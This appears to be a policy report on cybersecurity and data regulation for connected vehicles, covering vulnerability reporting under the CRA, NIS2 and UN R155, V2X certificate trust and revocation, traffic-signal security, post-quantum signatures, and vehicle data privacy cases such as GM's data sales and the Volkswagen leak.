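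Researchers at the security company BitSight began trying to reach MiCODUS in September 2021. CISA published its advisory in July 2022, and by 20 September MiCODUS had reportedly fixed its web platform and apps. CISA knew of no public exploits.

The MiCODUS tracker is made only for vehicles, but no type-approval rule requires its approval, so on the equipment reading it isn't part of the vehicle regime. No other EU law seems to cover its security fully. The tracker needs the company's web platform and apps to work, so they fall under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) along with it. MiCODUS has no known link to any vehicle manufacturer, yet its tracker can act on a vehicle by cutting off the fuel.

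A manufacturer that follows CISA's advisories would have seen the one about the tracker. To act on it, its staff would have needed a record linking the tracker to the company's cars. Medam assumes that no manufacturer keeps such records for devices that owners fit themselves. If so, the advisory would have matched no record, and nobody would have assessed it. The warning probably stopped there, but this is an inference because manufacturers' records are private.

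The CRA would have changed little if it had applied in 2022. MiCODUS would have had to report only if someone was exploiting the flaws or had caused a severe incident, and there is no public evidence of either. The contact address that BitSight's researchers needed becomes compulsory only for units supplied from December 2027. If the tracker counts as a component, MiCODUS would have no duties under the CRA.

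Even a prompt warning might not have helped a car manufacturer much. The tracker is wired in, so a change to the car's own software probably couldn't stop it from cutting the fuel. The manufacturer could have warned owners and dealers, which would have had some value, but MiCODUS should have done that itself.

### A charging controller

The CHARX SEC-3150, made by the German company Phoenix Contact, is a controller that manufacturers build into charging stations. Contestants attacked it seven times at Pwn2Own Automotive in January 2026. Four attempts succeeded fully, and the other three worked but relied partly on flaws that were already known. In July the German advisory service CERT@VDE published 20 flaws in this product family, the worst rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

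A manufacturer could do more with this warning than with the one about MiCODUS. It knows which charging protocols its cars use, so it can match the warning to them if it monitors charging advisories. It then needs to know whether anyone is exploiting the flaws, and only Phoenix Contact is likely to know that. In the meantime, the manufacturer can assess the risk provisionally and restrict what its cars accept from a charger, but Phoenix Contact has to fix the controller.

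A vehicle manufacturer could reasonably filter out some charger flaws. For example, Alpitronic's HYC50 fast charger shipped with a default password for the web page that operators use. This endangers the charging station but doesn't obviously open a route into a car.

### Who must tell whom, and how fast

Manufacturers also have duties under NIS2, the EU's network security directive, which regulates organisations rather than products. It covers medium and large vehicle manufacturers and many other organisations, including some that run roads or charging networks. Its reporting deadlines resemble the CRA's, but different events trigger a report and different bodies receive it.

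| | CRA | NIS2 | UN R155 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | The product maker | The organisation that suffers the incident | The manufacturer |
| What triggers a report | An exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | A significant incident | The yearly reporting date |
| Who receives it | A CSIRT and ENISA; affected users separately | A CSIRT or another national authority; sometimes customers | The approval authority |
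| Deadline | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report after a month | At least once a year |

NIS2 also depends on national laws, which some countries have not finished. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to notify it of complete legislation.

The same theft can therefore lead to very different deadlines. Suppose thieves unlock cars through the missing ownership check in the phone app described earlier. The manufacturer sells the app under its own name, so it counts as the maker of both the app and the server functions the app calls, and the CRA requires it to send an early warning within 24 hours. If the thieves instead use a flaw in the telematics unit, the CRA doesn't apply, and the incident can wait for the yearly report under UN R155 unless NIS2 or the EU's "serious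 risk" rule requires earlier reporting.

Medam infers this division of the backend from the Commission's guidance, and no court has tested it. The division also depends on how the manufacturer delivers the service. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, an app installed on a phone is a product, but remote software that the user only accesses is not. An owner who unlocks the car through a website might therefore get less protection than one who uses an app. Medam also concludes that the CRA wouldn't have covered the service behind the Volkswagen leak.

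### No duty to warn the manufacturer

None of these rules requires the maker of a charger or tracker to warn the manufacturers of the cars its product can reach. Under the CRA, the maker must notify a CSIRT, ENISA and its own users. From December 2027 it must also report a flaw in a bought-in component, such as a charger's chip, to whoever makes or maintains that component.

UN R155 requires manufacturers to monitor for vulnerabilities but can't make independent companies share them. NIS2 requires some organisations to warn their customers, but a vehicle manufacturer is rarely a customer of the company that made a driver's dashcam. According to Medam, a contract is the only defined route for sharing vulnerabilities in both directions, and no contract covered any of the 26 outside products that could reach a vehicle.

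Information may still arrive indirectly if a user passes on the product maker's notice, a CSIRT warns the public, or ENISA adds the flaw to the EU's vulnerability database. ENISA adds a flaw only once a fix or workaround exists and the product maker agrees, so the database is least useful while attackers are exploiting a flaw that has no fix yet.

Reporting flaws to product makers is also difficult. Wen, Chen and Lin (2020), whom Medam cites, studied 77 plug-in diagnostic devices on the US market and could find no contact for the makers of 30. Anyone can already ask a CSIRT to act as an intermediary under NIS2, which is the best option when a product maker doesn't answer. Once the CRA's rules on voluntary reports apply, a CSIRT that hears from a third party about an exploited flaw will have to inform the product maker.

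Medam also applied today's rules to seven past cases. In three, no route led from the product to a manufacturer's risk assessment. In the two charging cases, a route existed only if the manufacturer chose to watch for advisories. In the remaining two, the manufacturer's own group ran the faulty service and there was no gap. None of the seven involved proven criminal exploitation of a CRA product, so although the missing duty is a real gap in the law, nobody has yet shown that it led to an attack on a car.

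### Possible repairs

Some gaps can be closed without new law. Product makers already have to inform users of exploited flaws, where appropriate in a machine-readable format. Medam suggests that they also publish these notices and name the product's connection to the vehicle, such as the CAN bus, Bluetooth or a charging protocol. Vehicle manufacturers could then search the notices automatically.

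Manufacturers would also need records to match advisories against. They can't know about every device that owners buy, but they could keep a record for each category, such as "trackers that can cut the fuel" or "devices in the diagnostic port". An advisory about any such product would then reach someone who could assess it. An approval authority could ask for these records when it audits a CSMS, because UN R155 already requires the manufacturer to consider external devices.

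Medam proposes supplier contract terms on early warnings, lists of software components, evidence of exploitation and the date support ends. For products outside both regimes, companies could apply the CRA's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines internally and go to a CSIRT if the product maker hasn't responded before the deadlines expire. This would be useful practice, but careless companies would ignore it.

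A legal duty to warn vehicle manufacturers would reach further, but it has drawbacks. Details of an unrepaired flaw are valuable to criminals, and each new recipient could leak them. The CRA therefore lets a CSIRT delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. A dashcam fits almost any car, so its maker might have to notify dozens of manufacturers in the first days of an emergency, when its few engineers should be working on the fix. Manufacturers could receive so many irrelevant notices that they miss important ones. Companies like MiCODUS, which didn't answer researchers for months, may not comply with a new rule either.

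The reporting system is also less than three months old. The Commission must report by 11 September 2028 on how well the platform works, and legislators could reasonably wait for that evidence before adding a general duty.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The product maker would state in its existing CRA report whether the product can send commands to a vehicle or cut its fuel or power. If it can, and someone is exploiting the flaw, the CSIRT would forward the warning to one registered contact at each affected vehicle manufacturer, with only the details needed to protect the cars. This would add one question to the product maker's report and alert manufacturers only to attacks in progress. It would not have helped with the MV720 in 2022, when nobody was known to be exploiting its flaws. For flaws at that stage, the contact address and the publication of fixed vulnerabilities,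 both compulsory from December 2027, should help more.

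## Securing roadside equipment and messages between vehicles

Someone has to connect a charger or tracker to a car, but V2X messages arrive from unknown senders. A warning that a vehicle ahead has braked hard is useful only if the receiving car acts on it at once. The two cars have no time to exchange passwords or consult a server, so each message must carry its own proof of authenticity.

### How a car checks a message

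A vehicle with V2X broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking ten times a second. It signs each message with a secret key and backs it with a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to an enrolled device and lists what that device may send. According to ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems, the receiver verifies the signature, then follows the chain of certificates up to a "root" authority and checks whether that root is on the receiver's stored trust list. If it isn't, the receiver should reject the message.

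A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to track with a few radio receivers beside the road. Cars therefore carry many short-lived certificates that contain no name or number plate, and switch between them. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from an association of car and telecoms companies, includes a draft policy for North America in which each certificate lasts a week and a car has between 10 and 100 valid at once. A car may load certificates up to three years ahead because it may go a long time without a connection. At 20 certificates a week, a three-year supply is about 3,100.

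The certificate authority could also track cars if it knew which certificates belonged to the same car. The American design, set out in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), therefore divides the work of issuing certificates among several organisations. One handles the car's request and another signs the certificates, so neither can track the car alone.

### One false hazard warning

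An attacker could buy the V2X unit from a wrecked car while its certificates are still valid. The secret keys sit in a protected chip, but the attacker doesn't need to extract them, only to feed the unit false position and braking data, which it then signs. Parked near a motorway, the unit can falsely report a stationary car just beyond a bend.

An approaching car finds that a warning has a valid signature, a current certificate and a trusted root. Medam (2026) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that the signature shows the message came from an enrolled device but can't show that its content is true. The car could compare the warning with its own camera and radar data, but those sensors can't see around a bend, where V2X is most useful. At 100 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres between messages.

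The privacy design also helps the attacker, because the signature check does not reveal that 20 certificates belong to one unit. Modified software could use them all at once to simulate a queue of 20 cars, sending 200 messages a second. With the draft's maximum of 100 certificates, it could simulate a queue of 100 cars.

Drivers then round the bend and find an empty road. Their cars can send misbehaviour reports to a misbehaviour authority, which has to work out whether it is dealing with an attack, a broken satellite receiver or false reports. Suppose the authority decides after five days to revoke the unit's certificates. 5GAA's draft requires a new revocation list at least once a month, so in the worst case the list appears about 30 days later, and each car then has to download it. If the attacker transmits for an hour a day in the meantime, the unit sends about 1.3 million signed messages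 for each phantom car.

### Privacy against revocation

Listing thousands of nameless certificates one by one would make the revocation list unmanageably long. The American design avoids this with two "linkage authorities", each of which holds part of a secret for every car. When the misbehaviour authority revokes a car, the list publishes values from which any receiver can recognise all of that car's later certificates. The calculation works only forwards, so the car's earlier journeys stay hidden, but anyone can track its later messages. This loss of privacy is fair for an attacker but rather harsh for an owner whose satellite receiver is faulty, so the policy should give owners a quick way to have a repaired car reinstated.

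*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes two other designs that balance privacy and revocation differently. In one, several trusted parties together uncover a car's identity in order to revoke it. The other protects privacy fully but offers no way to revoke anything.

The EU's certificate policy, as drafted in 2019, avoids the problem by not revoking short-lived certificates. The authority that enrolled the car puts it on a confidential blocklist and refuses it new certificates. A car may hold up to three months' supply, so the attacker above could continue for that long.

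Requiring cars to collect certificates more often would shorten that period. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) suggested contact once or several times a day, but warned that even this might be too slow to stop a dangerous sender. A newer option in the American standard lets a car store locked certificates for years and collect a small code at intervals to unlock the next batch. The authority withholds the code from a revoked car.

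A three-month wait is tolerable while messages only trigger a warning symbol on the dashboard, but it is too long if cars brake automatically in response to them.

### What a car may do on its own

Instead of waiting for the authorities, a car could assess messages itself. Medam proposes that software in the car sort each message within 10 milliseconds into one of four classes: accept, drop, quarantine or escalate. Doubtful messages would go to a roadside computer, which would have up to 50 milliseconds to compare reports from several vehicles. Asking a distant server could take 50 to 200 milliseconds, often too long when the next message is due after 100. Medam has not simulated or tested the design.

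The software could discard a genuine emergency warning, so Medam's design escalates when it is unsure and lets the car drop a message on its own only if the timestamp is invalid. Medam found no automotive security standard that settles what a vehicle may do without human approval, and suggests that early systems might only escalate, with people confirming any stronger action. But nobody can confirm an action in a tenth of a second, so under that rule the car would still have to decide without approval whether to act on the suspect message or ignore it.

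A better rule would depend on whom a decision affects. A car that ignores a doubtful message is no worse off than a car without V2X, provided its own sensors can still trigger the brakes. The car could reasonably make that decision itself and keep a record of it. When only one unconfirmed source reports a hazard, it could slow gently instead of braking hard. Telling every car in the area to ignore a sender affects other people, so that power should belong to an accountable road operator, and each block should expire unless renewed.

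### Who runs the trust system

| | North America (5GAA's draft, 2025) | EU (policy as drafted in 2019) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the trusted roots | A committee of the managing organisation; three of five "electors" sign the list | A policy authority of governments and companies; one trust list manager signs the list |
| Who runs the roots | Certificate providers | States and companies, with an EU root for everyone else |
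| Who audits them | An accredited auditor, at least every three years | The same |
| Who pays | Members of the managing organisation; providers may charge the authorities below them | Root operators, who may pass the cost on to users |
| How a car is cut off | Revocation list, at least monthly | No new certificates; the old ones run out |
| Longest life of a root certificate | 30 years | 8 years |

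The North American column is only a proposal. In July 2025 neither the US nor Canada had a common policy, although several providers and the Canadian government had written their own. 5GAA gives the example of two devices whose certificates come from different providers. If neither provider's root trusts the other, the devices can't trust each other's messages, and one car will ignore a warning from the other even if both are working properly. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require V2X in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023, so no federal rule forces the providers to agree on a common policy.

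Europe has a working certificate system for authenticating messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. The Commission wrote the system's certificate policy into a regulation in 2019, but member states blocked the regulation that July, largely because it favoured one radio technology. The policy therefore applies only to those who join the system, not to every manufacturer. Slides by van der Linden (2021) show a pilot root certificate authority run by the Commission for anyone without their own, alongside state-run and private ones. The 2023 revision of the EU's directive on intelligent transport systems gave the system its own article, according to a note from the Council of the EU.

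In both columns the audited company chooses its own auditor, and outsiders can see little of the result. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* shows that Volkswagen's certificate for its root service expired on 27 February 2026. Volkswagen may well have renewed it, since the German auditor lists only certificates that customers agree to publish, but a road authority relying on the list couldn't tell whether it had. 5GAA's draft contradicts itself, because one clause makes audit results confidential and another requires applicants to publish them. Publishing them is better, because a provider's customers and competitors are the people most likely to notice a weak audit.

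No one is clearly liable when a vehicle wrongly trusts a message. The EU text requires the operators of the trust system to insure against their own errors, but in the example they made none, because the certificates were genuine. Both policies also exclude uses of certificates that could lead directly to death or injury. Their examples are nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons, but a lawyer could try to apply the wording to a car that brakes in traffic. On the website where it publishes the trust list, the European Commission disclaims responsibility for any use of the data. An injured driver would have to pursue the attacker or the manufacturer under ordinary law. A policy written for safety messages should at least not apply the death and injury exclusion to them.

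### Traffic signals and other public equipment

Roadside units send V2X messages about traffic signals, road works and hazards, and the signals increasingly receive messages too. In 2018, University of Michigan researchers simulated an attack on a signal control system that was sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and used messages from cars to set its timings. One car sending false data could block a whole approach to an intersection, and 22% of vehicles then took over seven minutes to make a half-minute trip.

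Other researchers have tested real equipment. In 2014 a Michigan road agency let researchers from the same university attack its network of nearly 100 signals. The radio links had no encryption and the devices still had their default passwords, so the researchers could change the lights. They could not turn every direction green, because a separate hardware unit in each cabinet switches the junction to flashing red if the signals conflict. In 2020 two Dutch researchers found that they could send false reports of approaching cyclists to signals in at least ten towns, working from home through apps meant to give bicycles a green light.

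Neither test caused a crash. The hardware unit in Michigan is a good model because it protected road users without anyone having to detect the attack, and a town can buy it once and then leave it alone. An attacker could still cause long queues, which would also delay ambulances.

The European Union notes in its revised directive that type approval covers devices installed in vehicles but not roadside equipment, for which the Commission's specifications could add separate checks. Makers of roadside units, like makers of chargers, will have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The directive lets the Commission order immediate countermeasures when an emergency compromises the integrity or availability of the services it covers. For example, the Commission can suspend the obligation to provide them.

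### What operators must do

NIS2 puts duties on those who run the equipment. It covers road authorities responsible for traffic management, operators of intelligent transport systems, and operators of public charging points, generally if they have at least 50 staff. They must assess their risks, handle incidents, keep backups, check their suppliers' security, and use encryption and multi-factor authentication where appropriate. Managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. The largest operators can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine public bodies.

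The duty to check suppliers is important for charging. In February 2022, chargers along Russia's M11 motorway stopped working and displayed insults to President Putin. The operator said a Ukrainian company had supplied key parts and kept remote access to them. An operator that follows NIS2 should know which suppliers have remote access to its chargers and be able to revoke that access.

Chargers raise the same question of trust as V2X when a car identifies itself and pays automatically once plugged in. According to EV Engineering & Infrastructure, an industry consortium has drawn up a trust list of six approved roots for this purpose and planned to add more in early 2026. If a charging company and a carmaker don't recognise each other's roots, the driver has to pay by bank card, which is a much less serious failure than an ignored hazard warning.

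The United States relies on guidance and funding conditions. The 2021 infrastructure law told the Federal Highway Administration to develop a tool that helps transport authorities prevent and handle cyberattacks, but does not require them to use it. A 2023 rule on federally funded chargers requires states to have cybersecurity strategies. It lists possible topics, such as software updates, outside testing and operation when the network fails, and lets each state choose which to cover. Federal transport grants commonly require applicants to show that they have considered cyber risks. These conditions apply to new projects but not to existing equipment, such as old signal cabinets, that no grant is paying to replace.

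### The road authority with no security staff

Most road authorities have little capacity to run the certificate systems that secure messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. CEDR's *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, a study for Europe's national road directors based on interviews and workshops, found few certificate specialists in the transport sector and few systems in full operation, though Austria and Germany had made progress. According to the study, many authorities are likely to buy the service from outside companies. A study by Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2025), lists what a country needs before it starts, including a national central station, a server for exchanging messages, certificate services and a security management system.

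Those are national bodies, whereas a town with 40 signals may have one traffic engineer and a maintenance contractor. NIS2 exempts public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their work. This spares small towns paperwork they couldn't do properly, but it also leaves the signals most likely to have default passwords without any compulsory protection. In the United States, the information-sharing centre that warned state and local governments of attacks lost its federal funding in September 2025 and now charges for membership.

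A national or regional authority could run certificates, remote access and monitoring for all its towns, and take on the legal duties that go with them. Towns would keep control of signal timings. Extending NIS2 to every town would instead produce many policies that go unread. Public buyers could also refuse equipment that ships with a shared password, has no guaranteed period of updates, or can show conflicting green signals after an attack on its software. A town can check for these faults with a one-page purchasing form.

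### Replacing the signatures

Today's V2X signatures use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST, the US standards agency, proposed in 2024 that federal systems stop using such signatures after 2035. A 2025 EU roadmap calls for replacing the riskiest uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as possible by 2035. A car sold today will be about nine years old in 2035, younger than the average car now on the road. Under 5GAA's draft, a security chip certified in 2026 could stay in use until 2041, and a root certificate issued in 2026 could remain valid until 2056.

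The replacements are much larger, which matters when cars share a narrow radio channel. If 100 cars are in range, they send 1,000 messages a second between them:

| Signature | Size | Signatures alone, 100 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current elliptic-curve method | 64 bytes | 0.5 Mbit/s |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 5.3 Mbit/s |
| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main standard | 2,420 bytes | 19.4 Mbit/s |

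The Wi-Fi-based radio in European V2X cars normally runs at 6 Mbit/s. At that rate, the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA does not fit, and Falcon, another such scheme, leaves almost no room for the messages. The industry will need shorter signatures, fewer signed messages or more radio spectrum.

The standards bodies have a procedure for moving to quantum-safe cryptography but no date. *Quantum-Safe Cryptography (QSC) Migration* (2023), from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, examines how to move these systems to new methods. The EU policy requires its governing authority to watch for weaknesses, choose new algorithms and set a transition period during which equipment must still support the old ones. But it only recommends that participants use hardware and software that can switch algorithms. This is the weakest part of the plan, since a car whose chip can't check a new signature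 will either drop out of the system or force everyone else to keep accepting the old kind.

In 2023 CISA, the US National Security Agency and NIST advised organisations to start early by listing where they use vulnerable cryptography and asking suppliers how they plan to replace it. In 2024 NIST also standardised SLH-DSA as a backup in case researchers find a weakness in ML-DSA, which rests on different mathematics. SLH-DSA's smallest signature is 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA-44's, so it suits occasional software updates much better than constant V2X messages.

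Manufacturers can replace the signatures on V2X messages later than most of a car's cryptography. A forged message is useful only when it is sent, so an attacker gains nothing by recording today's messages and breaking their signatures in 2040. The keys that protect software updates are more urgent, because manufacturers often fix them in a chip at the factory and anyone who can forge an update's signature can take over the car. Manufacturers should replace the update keys first, then the long-lived root certificates, and the message signatures last.

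Manufacturers also shouldn't build cars around a single replacement signature method. An approval authority can't know which method will still be secure in 2040, but it can ask the manufacturer to install a different one on a production car over the air and show that the car still accepts genuine updates and rejects forged ones.

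## Controlling vehicle data and access to it

Cryptographic keys can ensure that only authorised people read a car's data or change its software, but the law still has to specify who is authorised. It has to limit who receives data about drivers and guarantee that owners, and the repairers and insurers they choose, can get the access they need.

Controlling vehicle data involves both preventing sharing that drivers haven't agreed to and enabling sharing they request, and both tasks can concern the same kind of data. General Motors sold American drivers' driving records to data brokers without their consent until a newspaper exposed the sales in 2024, and US authorities later barred the company from such sales for five years. EU law generally requires a manufacturer to send speed and braking data, which are equally revealing, to an insurer if a European driver asks.

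### European data protection law

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number (VIN) is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. A tyre-pressure reading stored under a VIN can therefore be personal data too.

A manufacturer needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of such data. It may collect only the data that use requires, and must protect them and delete them when it no longer needs them. It has 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

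The European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on connected vehicles in 2021. They treat a connected car much like a phone, so a company needs the user's consent to read information stored in it unless the user has asked for a service that strictly requires it. Under the guidelines, the car should record its location only when the driver uses a function that needs it, not from the moment it starts. Data should stay in the car where possible, so an insurer that prices by driving style, for example, should receive a score and not the raw record of each trip. The guidelines aren't binding, but the board brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR.

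Consent is a weak protection when drivers can't tell what they are agreeing to. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024) found that one manufacturer's privacy policies covered only 110 vehicle properties, or 13% of those that appeared in its software. The manufacturer may not collect all the remaining properties, but the study found that it collected several that its policies left out.

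### The Volkswagen leak

Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, ran the cloud service behind the leak of December 2024. The German magazine Der Spiegel, which broke the story, reported that the data included precise positions for about 460,000 of the roughly 800,000 affected cars. Hegyi and Erdődi note that these included past as well as current locations. Reporters could follow the movements of two German politicians, and the data also covered police cars in Hamburg.

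The cause was a configuration mistake. Anyone who knew where to look could download a copy of an internal application's memory, which contained the keys to Cariad's cloud storage. No data protection authority appears to have announced a fine over the leak.

Better security would have prevented the leak, but collecting less data would have made it much less harmful. Der Spiegel reported that positions were accurate to about ten centimetres for Volkswagen and Seat cars, but only to about ten kilometres for Audi and Škoda cars. The leak could therefore reveal the driveway where a Volkswagen was parked, but only the general area for an Audi. Cariad said it used the data to improve batteries and charging, which hardly requires locations accurate to ten centimetres.

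### General Motors and the American penalties

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers through a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and some states have their own privacy laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to see their data, delete it, and stop a company from selling it. Since 2023, the act has also limited companies to data they need for a stated purpose. In general, a company in California may sell personal data until the customer objects, whereas one in the EU needs a legal basis before selling any.

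GM collected the data through OnStar, a service that gives directions and can call an ambulance after a crash. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), the company sold names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour to the data brokers Verisk and LexisNexis between 2020 and 2024, reportedly earning about $20 million nationwide. The brokers wanted to build driver ratings for insurers, and some insurers raised their customers' premiums. Californian drivers avoided these increases, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates.

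GM's privacy policy had stated that it did not sell driving or location data. Mozilla Foundation says GM told a senator's staff that it had also shared location data with other companies on every driver who activated the car's internet connection. Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026) reports that GM closed its driver-scoring programme, Smart Driver, less than two months after the New York Times exposed the sales in 2024.

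| Case | Alleged conduct | Sum | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda, California, March 2025 | Demanded too much personal information from people exercising rights such as opting out | $632,500 | Change its practices |
| GM, FTC, final order January 2026 | Collected, used and sold location and driving data without proper notice and consent | None | No disclosure to consumer reporting agencies for 5 years; consent and deletion duties for 20 |
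| Ford, California, March 2026 | Made people verify their identity before opting out | $375,703 | Change its practices |
| GM, California, May 2026 | Sold the data without notice and kept them too long | $12.75 million | No sales to consumer reporting agencies for 5 years; delete retained driving data within 180 days, with exceptions |

The Honda terms come from CPPA (2025) and the Ford terms from CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine* (2026). CPPA and CalPrivacy are the older and newer names of California's privacy agency. The second GM settlement still needed court approval when California announced it.

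The federal order has no fine because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first breach of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC explains that, until 2046, GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares connected-vehicle data, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Owners must also be able to request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and, if the car has the technology, turn off the collection of precise location data. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the order also covers trip times and radio listening linked to a person or vehicle. GM therefore has stricter duties than its competitors, a disparity that a general rule would avoid.

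It isn't clear that the $12.75 million GM agreed to pay would deter another manufacturer. If California accounted for about 12% of GM's data sales, in line with its share of the US population, GM earned about $2.4 million from Californians' data and agreed to pay roughly five times that. A company that thought its chance of being caught was below one in five could still expect to profit. The payment is also less than the $20 million GM earned from data sales nationwide. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, since GM ended Smart Driver long before any authority ordered it to.

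### 21 cars in a shielded tent

The GM case came to light through reporting and investigation. For the peer-reviewed paper *Automatic Transmission: An Empirical Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Vehicle Ecosystem* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University worked with the consumer group Consumer Reports to track where cars' data went.

In *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026), researchers put each of 21 cars from model years 2022 to 2025 in a tent that blocks radio signals and connected it to a Wi-Fi access point that logged its outgoing traffic. They recorded data with the cars parked, at moderate speeds, and during hard braking and swerving. They also tried every function of 30 companion apps. They accepted all terms and conditions, as a driver who wanted a fully working car would.

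James (2026) reports in *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one third party. Some reports give the figure as 19 manufacturers, but the sample included two Teslas. Recipients included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Cadillac Lyriq, Chevrolet Blazer, Lucid Air and two Teslas contacted the most advertising and analytics companies. The Mercedes-Benz EQS, Range Rover and Buick Envista contacted none, though they did contact other outside domains. GM makes both the Lyriq and the Envista, so cars from the same company can differ greatly. The Envista may have less connected software, but that is also the manufacturer's choice.

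The apps shared more, with 28 of the 30 sending data to at least one advertising or analytics company, according to *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* (Smalley, 2026). Seven apps, four from GM and one each from Honda, Nissan and Lincoln, sent a VIN together with an email address or location. A broker that already has a profile under that email address can then add the car to it, and in some cases the car's movements.

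Several manufacturers replied that links in their apps open outside web pages, where other companies place trackers. Many added that their contracts forbid some recipients to use or sell the data independently, and that sharing requires the customer's agreement. Consumer Reports answered that drivers often don't know what they agree to, and that some manufacturers warn that the car may not work if they opt out. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had already found in 2017 that 13 manufacturers offered customers few options besides giving up all connected services. Honda, unlike the others, told a tracking company to delete the location data it had received.

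The study shows where the cars sent data more clearly than what they sent, because much of the traffic was encrypted. The log could also have missed data that a car sent only through its own mobile connection. More importantly, the method can't detect what a manufacturer's backend passes on. A broker that bought records from the manufacturer's servers, as GM's buyers apparently did, would not have to appear in a car's traffic. A regulator who wants to find such sales has to inspect contracts and servers.

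### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of a connected product a right to the data it generates, whether they own, rent or lease it. A car manufacturer must give the user, free of charge, the data readily available to it, in the same quality it has itself and, where relevant and feasible, in real time. The user can also have the data sent to a repairer or an insurer, which may have to pay the manufacturer reasonable compensation.

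The right to access data under the EU Data Act covers raw and lightly processed data, such as speed or battery level. It doesn't cover conclusions the manufacturer draws with its own software, such as a prediction that a part will soon fail. The largest online platforms, which EU competition law calls "gatekeepers", can't receive data under this right. Google therefore can't use the Data Act to collect drivers' data, but it can still receive data through software that a manufacturer has installed in the car.

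A manufacturer and a user can agree to restrict access that would undermine legally required security and seriously endanger people. If the manufacturer refuses to share data on that ground, it must notify an authority. The exception is rightly narrow, because almost any data request carries some security risk.

The user under the Data Act isn't always the driver. An employer may lease the car that an employee drives, and an owner may want to know where a former partner has been. The Act therefore allows the manufacturer to give the user another person's data only if the GDPR permits it. Remote functions raise the same problem. A 2024 California law requires manufacturers to cut off another person's remote access within two business days of a request from a driver with a legal right to the car.

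The Data Act lets repairers read a car's data but not send the car commands, and most modern repairs involve both.

### Who may use the diagnostic port

After the Jeep attack, FCA put a security gateway between the diagnostic port and the rest of the car. An independent garage that wanted to do more than read data had to register, connect its tool to FCA's server and pay. The repair chains ATU and Carglass sued in Germany, and in October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for them. It held that manufacturers could not set conditions for access beyond those listed in EU type-approval law, even for cybersecurity.

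Manufacturers then had a real difficulty. UN R155 required them to protect the port against attack, while access law prevented them from asking who was using it. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), in force since 23 June 2026, resolves this by specifying the checks a manufacturer may make, which become stricter as the repairer does more:

- Any tool can read fault codes and the VIN without authentication.
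- To make a change that doesn't alter the software, such as testing a valve or resetting a service light, the garage may have to prove its identity. It needs liability insurance and a genuine business in the car trade, and the manufacturer can set no other condition for authorising it.
- To reprogram a control unit or pair a new one with the car, the individual mechanic may also have to be identified, and the tool may have to stay online throughout.

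The manufacturer can't charge for access through the port or restrict independent garages more than its own dealers. The company that makes the diagnostic tool verifies the garage and normally gives the manufacturer only a pseudonym, so the manufacturer doesn't learn which rival is repairing its cars. The manufacturer can obtain the garage's name when it investigates a security incident, tampering or a liability claim.

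### One brake repair

Suppose a car arrives at an independent garage with a brake warning light caused by a failed control unit. The mechanic reads the fault codes, tests the valves, fits a new original unit and pairs it with the car. The law could have let the manufacturer lock the diagnostic port, required the authenticated access described above, or relied on a neutral server. A neutral server belongs to an independent company that receives data from manufacturers' backends and passes them on to anyone the owner has approved.

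| | Locked port | Authenticated access | Neutral server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the fault codes | Dealers only, except for emissions data | Any tool | Yes, if the manufacturer supplies them |
| Test the valves | Dealers only | Verified tool and garage | No |
| Pair the new unit | Dealers only | Verified mechanic, with a continuous connection | No |
| Who learns of the repair | Dealer and manufacturer | Tool maker; the manufacturer sees a pseudonym | Server company |
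| What a thief gains from a stolen login | Whatever the dealer could do | Limited access to a car the thief can reach physically | Data on every car whose owner approved that garage |

If the diagnostic port is locked, the garage can replace the brake pads but must send the car to a dealer for the control unit. A neutral server would help the garage notice the fault before the car arrives, but the mechanic would still need the port to repair it. The server suits insurers and fleet managers, who mostly want to read data. Repairers also object that the manufacturer decides what data reaches the server.

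Of the three options, only authenticated access lets the garage finish the job. But the manufacturer may limit credentials for changes to 24 hours, so if the mechanic tests the valves on Monday and the part arrives on Wednesday, the tool has to fetch new credentials. If the manufacturer's server is down on Wednesday, the repair has to wait. Dealers would have the same problem, because the regulation requires equal server performance for both.

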